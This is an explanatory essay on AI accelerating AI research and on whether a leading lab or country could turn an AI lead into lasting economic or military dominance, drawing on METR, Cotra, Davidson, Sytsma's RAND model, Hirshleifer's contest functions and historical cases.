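Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true, because if discoveries get harder to make over time, AI might do much of the work and only keep progress at its old pace. Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with faster launches, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

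Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the company for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

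METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. That drop could mean that Anthropic was speeding up more than its rivals, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests.

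Part of the increase may also have been a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user replotted the data and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, suggests that the jump may have come from unusually heavy use of computing power, in which case progress could slow again. METR's finding on compute is evidence against heavy compute use as the full explanation.

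If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through both better methods and more training compute, so methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace at which methods improve depends on the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

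The same square root limits how quickly followers fall behind. Suppose the leader's AI makes its researchers nine times as fast, and a rival's AI makes its own only 4.5 times as fast. If both have the same computing power and better methods normally supply half of all progress, the leader advances at twice the old pace and the rival at 1.56 times. The rival therefore moves at 78% of the leader's speed, even though its AI is half as helpful. Without any leaks, it would fall about 2.6 months further behind each year. If leaks let it close 10% of the gap each month, its lag would settle at about 2.2 months.

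But these speeds may not stay constant. Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, as each better model speeds up work on the next, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period. A two-month lead would be worth far more if progress kept accelerating.

### Whether rivals have kept up

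Doubling its pace for a year should have put Anthropic well ahead if its rivals had not sped up too. It would have led a rival that started level by a year of progress at the old pace, or six months at the new one. Public models show no such lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

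The forecasting company FutureSearch noted that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on one index when it came out, four points ahead. By the summer, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI had left Google's best about 15 points behind. By October, Google had recovered enough to be closer to the frontier on a different index, Epoch's, than it had been since February. Some of these changes reflect release dates, since a developer's ranking can fall for months while its next model is in training. Still, they suggest that a large rival can match a leading public model within months, even if AI has not significantly sped up the rival's research, as Google reported of its own.

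Open-weight developers, who usually have less computing power, take longer to catch up in some fields. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scored about the same in cybersecurity as the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier.

Public rankings can miss a lead in models that a company has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on internal models that rivals can neither buy nor study. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary customers use. A customer with the same model would therefore get much less research out of it.

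Unlike UberTool, Anthropic sells its models widely, which brings in money for research but also gives competitors something to imitate. It keeps its research methods to itself, however. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that leading companies would "go quiet" in this way as AI began to speed up their research. We don't know how much of a lead the hidden methods provide, but Anthropic evidently believes its rivals could use them.

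## When a country's lead grows instead of fading: two models

An AI developer can use its best models to speed up its own research, but a country can use such models across its whole economy. If AI and robots can do any job, a country can spend part of its output on building more of them, which then produce more output. Tom Davidson and Sytsma have each modelled whether this could turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one, Davidson in Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world and Sytsma in the RAND report on decisive economic advantage. Both conclude that it could, but only if the leader's advantages build on each other faster than they spread to everyone else.

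### What happens when larger economies grow faster

If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same, however high the rate. Davidson expects this pattern to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do both the mental and the physical work that people do. A country today cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but with AGI it could, so its growth rate might keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

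He illustrates accelerating growth with a hyperbolic curve:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. On this curve, an economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. In the next table, two separate economies start at 25 and 10, with k at 0.001.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
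|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2.5% | 10 | 1.0% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 5% | 12.5 | 1.3% | 4 |
| 36 | 250 | 25% | 15.6 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 39 | 1,000 | 100% | 16.4 | 1.6% | 61 |

The larger economy pulls away slowly for 20 years and then leaves the other far behind. Its output would be infinite in year 40, which is impossible, so the formula can only describe a limited period. But the argument does not depend on infinite output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the curve e^(t²), which never becomes infinite but has a steadily rising growth rate. A leader one unit of time ahead on that curve is about 20 times as large as the follower when the follower is at t = 1, and about 150 times as large when the follower is at t = 2.

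In both examples the follower repeats the leader's growth after a fixed delay. The smaller economy in the table reaches 25 in year 60, so it is always 60 years behind. As in the earlier formula for a fixed lag, e^(gT), the same lag produces a larger ratio when growth is faster. Davidson's example is an economy 50% larger than its rival, which at 3% growth is about 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. The argument therefore holds only if growth becomes extremely fast and the lag stays the same.

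### Why the leader would need more than half of world output

Countries that trade share much of what makes them grow, so Davidson treats a group of trading partners as one large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. With the same value of k, their combined economy would go from three times the size of America's to nine times in ten years.

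A leader with less than half of world output therefore has little power to demand terms that would raise its share, because refusing to trade would make that share shrink towards zero. With more than half, it could turn down any deal that would stop it from outgrowing its partners.

Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its ratio to theirs would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 73% of the world total. The same relative growth would take China from 1:4 to 8:4, or two-thirds of the total.

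This comparison is weak because 1500 was more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. On Maddison's estimates, British output grew only about 1.9-fold relative to the rest of the world between 1820 and 1870, although industrialisation had begun some decades earlier. The same relative growth would raise the United States' share of world output from 25% to just under 39%.

A group of allies would start with a larger share of world output than any one country. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%. But this small majority would matter very little until growth had been explosive for some time. If the bloc and the rest of the world each followed the hyperbolic formula, the bloc's output would have to grow about 50-fold before it was twice that of the rest, whatever the value of k.

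### Suppliers that the leader cannot easily replace

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could produce such chips alone. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be very expensive, and imagines it might cut every country's output to a third. In that case, a leader that had most of world output before the break would still have most of it afterwards.

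The leader could threaten to break off trade to get better terms, or it could withdraw from trade gradually. Davidson finds gradual withdrawal especially plausible, because the leader's output would grow more slowly for a while but wouldn't fall. If economies were doubling every year or even every week, a government might think dominance was worth a short slowdown.

This answer assumes that everyone loses about equally. Suppose a leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output, and the other countries, which still have ASML, produce 40. If the leader's output falls to a third and the others' falls only to half, each side produces 20 units and the leader no longer has a majority.

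A supplier like ASML could also wait for a better offer. In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson pointed out that if the leader in AI were only six months ahead, ASML could refuse the leader's terms and deal with the next developer. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, or pay ASML's suppliers and build the machines itself. Davidson expected building the machines to take many months, because ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output. Existing companies might therefore keep a large part of the gains, as owners of scarce complementary assets did in Teece's cases.

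### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson takes the spread of technology much more seriously than the other objections. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph of how the model's performance improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. Followers can also train their own models on the output of models they rent, and take apart any chip or robot they manage to buy.

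The hyperbolic formula shows how much growth followers need from copying to keep up. Suppose the leader is 2.5 times as large as the follower and grows at 2.5% a year. The follower grows at 1% by itself, so it needs another 1.5 percentage points from copying to keep the size ratio constant. When the leader's growth reaches 25%, the follower grows at 10% by itself and needs 15 points from copying, so the contribution from copying has to rise tenfold, just as the leader's growth did.

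Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that leaks would speed up much less than research, told Davidson that copying would not keep pace with research either. If engineers need months to work out how a new product was made, and the leader is advancing at 100 times the normal speed, their copy will be obsolete before they finish it. Secrets might also become easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human employees would know them. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because copiers start with more clues.

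The two were partly imagining different situations. Kokotajlo had in mind a country that gets superintelligence months before anyone else, while Davidson assumed that other countries could build or buy AI that was nearly as good. Davidson agreed that in an explosive period of AI research, a six-month lead might be worth 1,000 times as many researchers, each of them much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Copying could then be too slow for other countries to catch up.

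But Davidson expected progress in software to level off eventually. Other countries would then have AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps with years of building factories and robots still to come. Kokotajlo thought this building would happen so fast that the leader would by then have more than half of the capital that mattered for future growth. They disagree about how quickly robots can build more robots, and no historical evidence settles the question. Access to AI in 2026 is closer to what Davidson assumed, since several developers sell models of similar quality and free models are some months behind.

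Even if a leading country could in principle block copying, its own companies would have reasons not to. American developers would compete to sell AI to foreign firms because the developers would earn the revenue, while the country would lose future share of world output. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so Davidson expects most new kinds of machine to come from factories abroad. Production would then tend to stay there as robots built more robots.

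A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop many of these sales. Davidson notes that excluding other democracies from trade would conflict with many Americans' values. He concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest only if it had more than half of world output, accepted some short-term losses and made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

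Davidson suggests two ways this might happen. An American-led alliance might try to outgrow authoritarian countries, and export restrictions on AI chips are already a step in that direction. Or a small group might seize control of the United States and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. He is unsure whether the United States or its allies could reach 90% of world output.

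### Why a winning bloc might split

Members of a bloc might also worry about what happens after they have won. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer an arrangement in which nobody tries to outgrow anybody else.

Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, since its members might not expect any smaller group to find an equally strong reason to leave. AI might also help countries make promises they could not break. Within a single country, the government could prevent one part from breaking away. This is less certain if a few owners of AI produce most of the country's output, because the government would then depend on them for most of its tax revenue.

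### Making a temporary lead permanent

Growth cannot accelerate forever. Once the leader reaches the limits of what technology can do, followers can catch up even if they copy slowly. Davidson argues that the leader could avoid this by taking resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might be able to claim 90% of the solar system's resources, and it would still have them after everyone else had learned to make the same machines.

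In that case the country's share would stay at 90%, so expanding into space would only preserve the dominance it already had. A country with only 60% of world output would need some further advantage to become dominant, such as a rule that the first to arrive can keep everything. Davidson leaves open whether the race for space would work like that.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, and finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily avoid sales that would help its rivals copy it. But it would need to own more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival's AI caught up. He puts the world's stock of such capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion could pass that total in nine months if its capital doubled every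 month.

Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year just after AGI arrives, and at that rate the company would need more than eight and a half years. He later added that the company would probably do most of its building after its AI had improved far beyond that point, which makes faster doubling more plausible. The company would still have to avoid government intervention throughout.

### Three gaps that can widen one another

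In Davidson's argument, a leader pulls away because it is larger. Sytsma's report, which RAND published in February 2026, describes two blocs that can start with equal incomes. One gets a temporary head start in AI, and Sytsma asks whether its lead then fades or grows. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower could not realistically restore the balance without a large outside shock.

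In the model, the technology gap (X) compares the quality of the blocs' AI, and the deployment gap (Z) compares how widely they use it. The model adds a hardware gap (H), which compares their capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity. As before, each gap is the logarithm of a ratio.

A bloc can close one gap and remain behind on the others. In a separate summary of the model, Sytsma gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model that appeared to match leading American ones when it came out in January 2025. This narrowed the technology gap but did not give China more data centres or spread AI more widely through its economy. Conversely, China might gain an economic lead through infrastructure and widespread use without the best AI models.

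Once the head start has ended, the gaps change each year according to these equations:

change in X = λx·X + β·(the smaller of Z and H)

change in Z = λz·Z + ρ·X − τ·(Z − H, if this is above zero)

change in H = λh·H + μ·(income gap)

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | how the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | how the deployment gap affects its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
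| λh | how the hardware gap affects its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | how much using AI more widely improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | how much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | how strongly a shortage of hardware limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | how much higher income speeds up hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A negative λ means a gap fades by itself, as knowledge spreads and the follower invests. At λ = −0.2, half of the gap would disappear in about three and a half years if nothing renewed it.

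If both blocs have plenty of hardware, only X and Z matter. Wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. When λx and λz are both negative, the lead grows if

βρ > λx × λz

Suppose both λs are −0.2 and the two gaps start at the same size. Each gap then loses 20% of its size a year, but the other gap adds to it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the addition is 10%, so each gap shrinks by 10% a year and halves in about seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the addition is 30%, so each gap grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the underlying ratio. In the second case, a leader whose technology is 1.5 times as good as the follower's would be 2.25 times as good after seven years and about five times as good after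 14.

Knowledge leaks to the follower at the same rate in both examples. A leader that learns enough from using AI widely can therefore pull away even while followers steadily copy it, and even if AI doesn't speed up its own improvement.

### When hardware is scarce

A shortage of hardware holds the leader back, because it can learn only from the AI it is able to run. But a richer bloc can also afford to build more data centres. These let it run more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income further. If investment responds quickly to productivity, Sytsma finds that the lead grows when

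βμ > λx × (λh + μ)

With λx and λh at −0.2 and β at its maximum of 1, μ must be above about 0.033. The bottom of μ's range, 0.003, represents spending about 0.3% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, a figure Sytsma bases on worldwide cloud spending in 2025. The top represents a wartime effort of 10% of GDP. In this example, even with the strongest possible learning from use, reinvestment would have to be about 11 times the bottom of the range.

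Slow investment delays part of the effect on incomes. Capital receives 30% of income in the model, so 70% of any gap in technology and deployment affects income immediately, and the rest follows as the leader builds up its capital. If hardware is plentiful, this delay doesn't affect whether the lead eventually grows or fades.

### When the technology gap feeds itself

The lead also grows if λx is positive, which means that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI by more than diffusion slows the gap's growth. A positive λx represents Yudkowsky's self-improving AI. It rules out a return to equality for all values of the other parameters within their ranges.

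Sytsma sets the maximum at 0.5. The calculation starts with an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, or grows by about 1.4 a year in logarithms. If automated research made the leader's progress four times as fast, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this gain matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the speed-up is unavailable to the follower, which leaves about 0.5.

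This calculation does not justify the way the model uses the result. A leader that improves by an extra 0.5 every year adds the same amount to the gap each year, whereas a λx of 0.5 adds half of the existing gap, so the yearly addition keeps growing. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The estimate is therefore evidence that a leader might improve faster, but not that its lead would grow faster as it gets larger.

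### How often the leader became a hundred times richer

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and drew most parameters at random, with every value in the range equally likely. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was fast in half the runs and slow in the rest. The table shows the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closing | Gap growing, but below 100-fold | Income gap of 100-fold or more by year 20 |
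|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more common, but the share of runs in which the blocs converged stayed between 20% and 24% in every group. This is because the feedback terms determine whether a lead grows, while the head start affects how large it gets in 20 years.

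A 100-fold gap is far larger than the one between Western and other countries in 2000, when Western countries had about 7.2 times the average income of the others after nearly two centuries of divergence. To go from equality to a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader would have to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year. Many other runs that counted as diverging did not reach 100-fold, and their average income ratio at the end was only 1.3.

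These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they can't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is above zero. In about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, the leader's technology gap was therefore set to reinforce itself, and these runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps.

| | λx above zero | λx below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Runs (approximate) | 2,500 | 1,500 |
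| Runs that reached a 100-fold gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share | 78% | 5% |

The draws assume a 62.5% chance that the gap reinforces itself. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would get an overall figure of about 13%, and someone who puts it at 90% would get about 71%. The simulations show how much the result depends on this assumption, but they provide no evidence about which value is right.

The results also depend on the ranges for β and ρ, which both run from 0 to 1 because, Sytsma says, nobody has a historical basis for estimating either. Such high values make the flywheel condition easy to satisfy. About 86% of random draws with a negative λx would meet it, yet only two runs reached a 100-fold gap through the flywheel alone. In most of the others, deployment probably grew until the leader ran short of hardware. The remaining 80 runs without a self-feeding technology gap depended on the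 leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

These routes took longer to produce extreme gaps. Sytsma gives a median of about 14.5 years to reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about ten years when the technology gap was self-reinforcing. The fastest cases took about three years. A follower might therefore have more time to respond if the leader's advantage comes from infrastructure instead of self-improving AI.

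### Whether a follower could still stop the leader

Sytsma next took the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and restricts its access to chips and infrastructure. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of foreign markets. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

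| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, technology gap feeds itself | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Containment, technology gap feeds itself | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Denial, other cases | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, other cases | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Strong denial usually prevented a 100-fold gap when the lead depended on deployment and hardware, but usually failed to when the technology gap was self-reinforcing. Where it failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 6.9 years in the deployment and hardware cases, but by only 1.3 years in the self-reinforcing cases. The figures for the deployment and hardware cases come from only about 80 runs, so they are less precise than they look.

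This contrast comes partly from the policy sizes Sytsma chose. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, which makes it negative in just 12% of the draws in which it was positive. In a run where λx is 0.3, the policy lowers it to 0.24 and the gap keeps growing. A more drastic policy might do better, so the results do not show that a self-feeding lead would be unstoppable.

Acting earlier helped. When the technology gap was self-reinforcing, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap in about a quarter of cases if the follower started early. Sytsma concludes that, in general, a weak response made early works better than a strong one made late. The other cases support this less clearly. At a fivefold gap, strong denial succeeded about three times as often as weak denial, and its success rate changed little across the earlier starting points.

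The follower must also be able to carry out these policies. It cannot restrict the leader's supply of chips unless it, or a country willing to help, controls something the leader cannot replace. ASML's machines give the Netherlands such control today, but a follower without an ally like that could do little to imitate full-stack denial.

### Trade, allies and the follower's own income

The largest omission from Sytsma's model is trade between the two blocs. A follower might buy AI services from the leader and share in the benefits, especially if several companies competed to sell them. It might also come to rely on them and put less effort into developing its own. The model includes neither effect, so it cannot be used to judge which would be stronger.

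The model also doesn't describe how technology moves from one bloc to the other. The λ terms stand for licensing, imitation, spying and everything else that helps the follower catch up, and each stays constant for 20 years. A follower that falls further behind has more to copy, so it might catch up faster. Sytsma notes that the gap could then become very large but stay finite, instead of growing forever. The λs might instead weaken if the leader learned to keep its methods secret.

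Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and remains under its operators' control. While people still do much of the work, extra AI may add less to output, which weakens the feedback loops that depend on deployment. In an appendix, Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage is still possible under those conditions, but its timing would probably change.

Davidson thinks a leader needs more than half of world output because other countries could form a coalition against it. Sytsma's model has only two blocs, so no coalition can form. In that model, a lead of any size grows once the feedback is strong enough, so a small country could in principle pull away from a much larger one. This might be much harder if the model included third countries that could trade with the follower or sell hardware to whichever side offered more.

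The model also covers only relative gains. In a run that ends with a 100-fold gap, the follower's income might have risen, stayed the same or fallen. For example, its people could be ten times as rich as at the start if the leader's people had become a thousand times as rich.

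## From a lead to power over others

A country can be far richer than its neighbour and still have no way to make it obey. To turn a lead in AI into power over others, a leader would have to win a contest, such as a war or a struggle for control of a government. A small edge can decide who gets everything in such a contest. In a market, by contrast, a firm with a slightly better product may take only some of its rivals' customers, and buyers gain whichever firm they choose.

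Economists describe this with a contest success function, which turns each side's strength into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies the standard version to wars, lawsuits and election campaigns:

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here a and b are the two sides' strengths, and p is the first side's chance of winning, or its share if the sides can divide the prize. The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage is. Each side has a nearly even chance when m is close to zero, but the stronger side almost always wins when m is very large.

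| Leader's chance of winning | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader is 20% stronger | 55% | 59% | 71% |
| Both sides then double their strength | 55% | 59% | 71% |
| Only the leader doubles its strength | 71% | 85% | 99% |

When m is 2, a leader that is 20% stronger than its rival wins 59% of the time. If the leader alone doubles its strength, it wins 85% of the time. If both sides double their strength, the leader's chances stay at 59%. A weapon that both sides adopt equally may therefore cost each of them a lot of money without improving either side's chances of winning.

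Victories can also build on each other. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, argues that one side will probably dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low. Suppose two sides repeatedly divide a prize according to the formula, and each side's winnings become its strength in the next round. Each round raises the ratio of their strengths to the power m. After four rounds, a 20% edge becomes an 18-fold advantage if m is 2, but shrinks to about 1% if m is 0.5.

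Hirshleifer's 1989 paper also proposes a version that depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of the ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

If k is 0.02, a side with 120 units of strength wins 60% of the time against a side with 100. If both sides double their strength, the difference grows from 20 to 40 and the leader's chance of winning rises to 69%. An advance that everyone adopts would then favour the leader, which fits Ravallion's suggestion that inequalities of power may track absolute differences.

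Hirshleifer expects the ratio version to fit open battlefields where both sides have full information, and the difference version to fit wars with places to hide, poor information and tired victors. In such wars, a weak side can keep something even if it doesn't fight. In one example, the side that values the prize less gives up at once and keeps about 7% of it.

Nobody knows which version, or what value of m, would describe a conflict between countries with advanced AI. The evidence is thin even for past wars. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reviews the few attempts to estimate such functions. In one, Rotte and Schmidt's study of battles since 1600, better leadership raised an attacker's chance of victory by 45 percentage points and better morale by 27. Having more soldiers also helped, but better technology had no clear effect. The historians who rated the armies knew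 who had won, which may have inflated the scores for leadership and morale. Armies that meet in major battles may also have fairly similar weapons, so the study is a poor guide to what happens when one side is a generation ahead.

### When governments care who gains more

A government's attitude to a rival's gains depends on what the rival could do with them. Scholars of international relations argued about this in the late 1980s and 1990s. Liberal institutionalists held that states mostly pursue absolute gains, and that international institutions help them cooperate by making it harder to cheat. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied on behalf of realists, who stress that no world government protects states from each other. A state must therefore ask whether a deal helps its partner more than itself, because the partner might become an enemy. Grieco expressed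 the benefit of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose a deal would give one country 3 and its partner 5. If k is 1, the first country values the deal at 1 and accepts it. If k is 2, it values the deal at −1 and refuses, even though the deal would make it richer.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that this concern can seriously impede cooperation between two states but weakens as the number of competitors grows. For example, in a world of only two countries, each with an output of 100, the deal lowers the first country's share of total output from 50% to 49.5%. With ten such countries, the same deal raises its share from 10% to 10.2%, because the other eight gain nothing. If the first country refuses, its partner can also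 often make a similar deal with another country.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, cite Snidal as showing that relative gains are unlikely to matter much whenever more than two states are involved. But Snidal himself allowed that concern about relative gains might still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are far more important than the rest. This exception is relevant to AI because the United States and China are well ahead of other countries.

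The result also depends on how states measure gains. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, assumes that states compare percentage gains and that their number grows because one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. With these assumptions, concern about relative gains continues to inhibit cooperation under many conditions.

Grieco's formula doesn't explain why k is high for some pairs of countries and low for others. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces the difference to the constraints states face, not to their preferences. If the expected losses from war are low enough to make attacking tempting, a state has to worry that its partner will use today's gains to attack it. If the losses would be too high for anyone to start a war, the same state can accept a deal that helps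 its partner more than itself. Keohane and Martin point out that even John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, accepted that relative gains may matter less when defence is strong, for example when each side's nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack.

Contest functions can include an advantage for the defender. If we multiply the defender's term in the first formula by three, an attacker who is 20% stronger wins 32% of the time instead of 59%. AI could increase or reduce the defender's advantage. If it helped a country find its rival's missile submarines, both governments would have reason to care much more about relative gains, even if neither had become more hostile.

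A large enough lead would also weaken a common argument for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives an example in which each side loses 3 over three rounds if both cooperate and 15 if both cheat. Countries that expect to keep dealing with each other therefore have a reason to cooperate. But according to the post, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one side can eliminate the other. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage could not count on a later round in which to retaliate.

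### What earlier military leads achieved

In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that was faster than its predecessors, with ten heavy guns instead of the usual four. It made older battleships obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. Germany began to build similar ships the following year. Both countries were starting from almost nothing in the new class of ship, so Britain's decades of earlier shipbuilding counted for much less.

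Britain might have lost that advantage anyway, because the United States and Japan were already planning ships with more heavy guns. Moving first gave it a head start, and it had the shipyards and money to stay ahead. It entered the First World War with about 20 dreadnoughts to Germany's 13. Cheap autonomous drones could similarly reduce the value of a modern fleet, in which case the United States would have the most to lose.

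The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and by far the largest economy, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. This was partly because it had very few bombs, around nine in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and partly because the Soviet army could have threatened Western Europe if war broke out. Many Americans also wanted their soldiers home, and few would have supported a war of conquest against a recent ally.

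The nuclear case therefore shows that a large lead in one weapon does not necessarily bring domination within four years. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a country whose AI could run weapons factories, fly aircraft and plan operations might not be short of weapons for long, and it would need fewer soldiers who might object.

Once both superpowers could survive an attack and strike back, extra warheads added little to either side's power. A country with 1,000 warheads cannot safely attack one that would still have 100 after the attack. The ratio of strengths matters much less when the weaker side can do unbearable damage. To do that, it needs enough weapons in absolute terms, but it doesn't need to match its enemy's arsenal.

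Industrial weapons enabled conquest where the other side could not adopt them in time. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns, artillery and gunboats killed more than 10,000 opponents in a few hours and lost about 50 men. But Ethiopia's rulers had spent years importing modern rifles and artillery when their army defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and the country stayed independent for another 40 years. European powers had agreed in 1890 to restrict sales of modern firearms across much of Africa, an early form of export control. Ethiopia's success shows how much the failure of such controls could matter.

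Weapons only partly explain colonial conquest. European empires also recruited local soldiers and exploited divisions among their opponents. In India, most of the soldiers who fought for the British were Indian. The conquerors needed the cooperation of many people they ruled, which in principle gave those people some power to resist.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers demand a lot of both, and few countries have mastered them. A navy has to pay for the ships, train pilots, coordinate flights and accept that battleships no longer decide wars. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation, so a rich state can adopt them more easily. Suicide bombing costs little, yet some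 long-established armed groups, such as the Basque organisation ETA, never took it up.

On this account, expensive innovations tend to favour existing powers, while innovations that require new ways of working can hurt them. AI could do both, because training the best models takes enormous amounts of money, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and a smaller army might reorganise around it sooner than a larger one. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in business, where computers were worth more to firms with the right management.

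### How a lead in AI could become power

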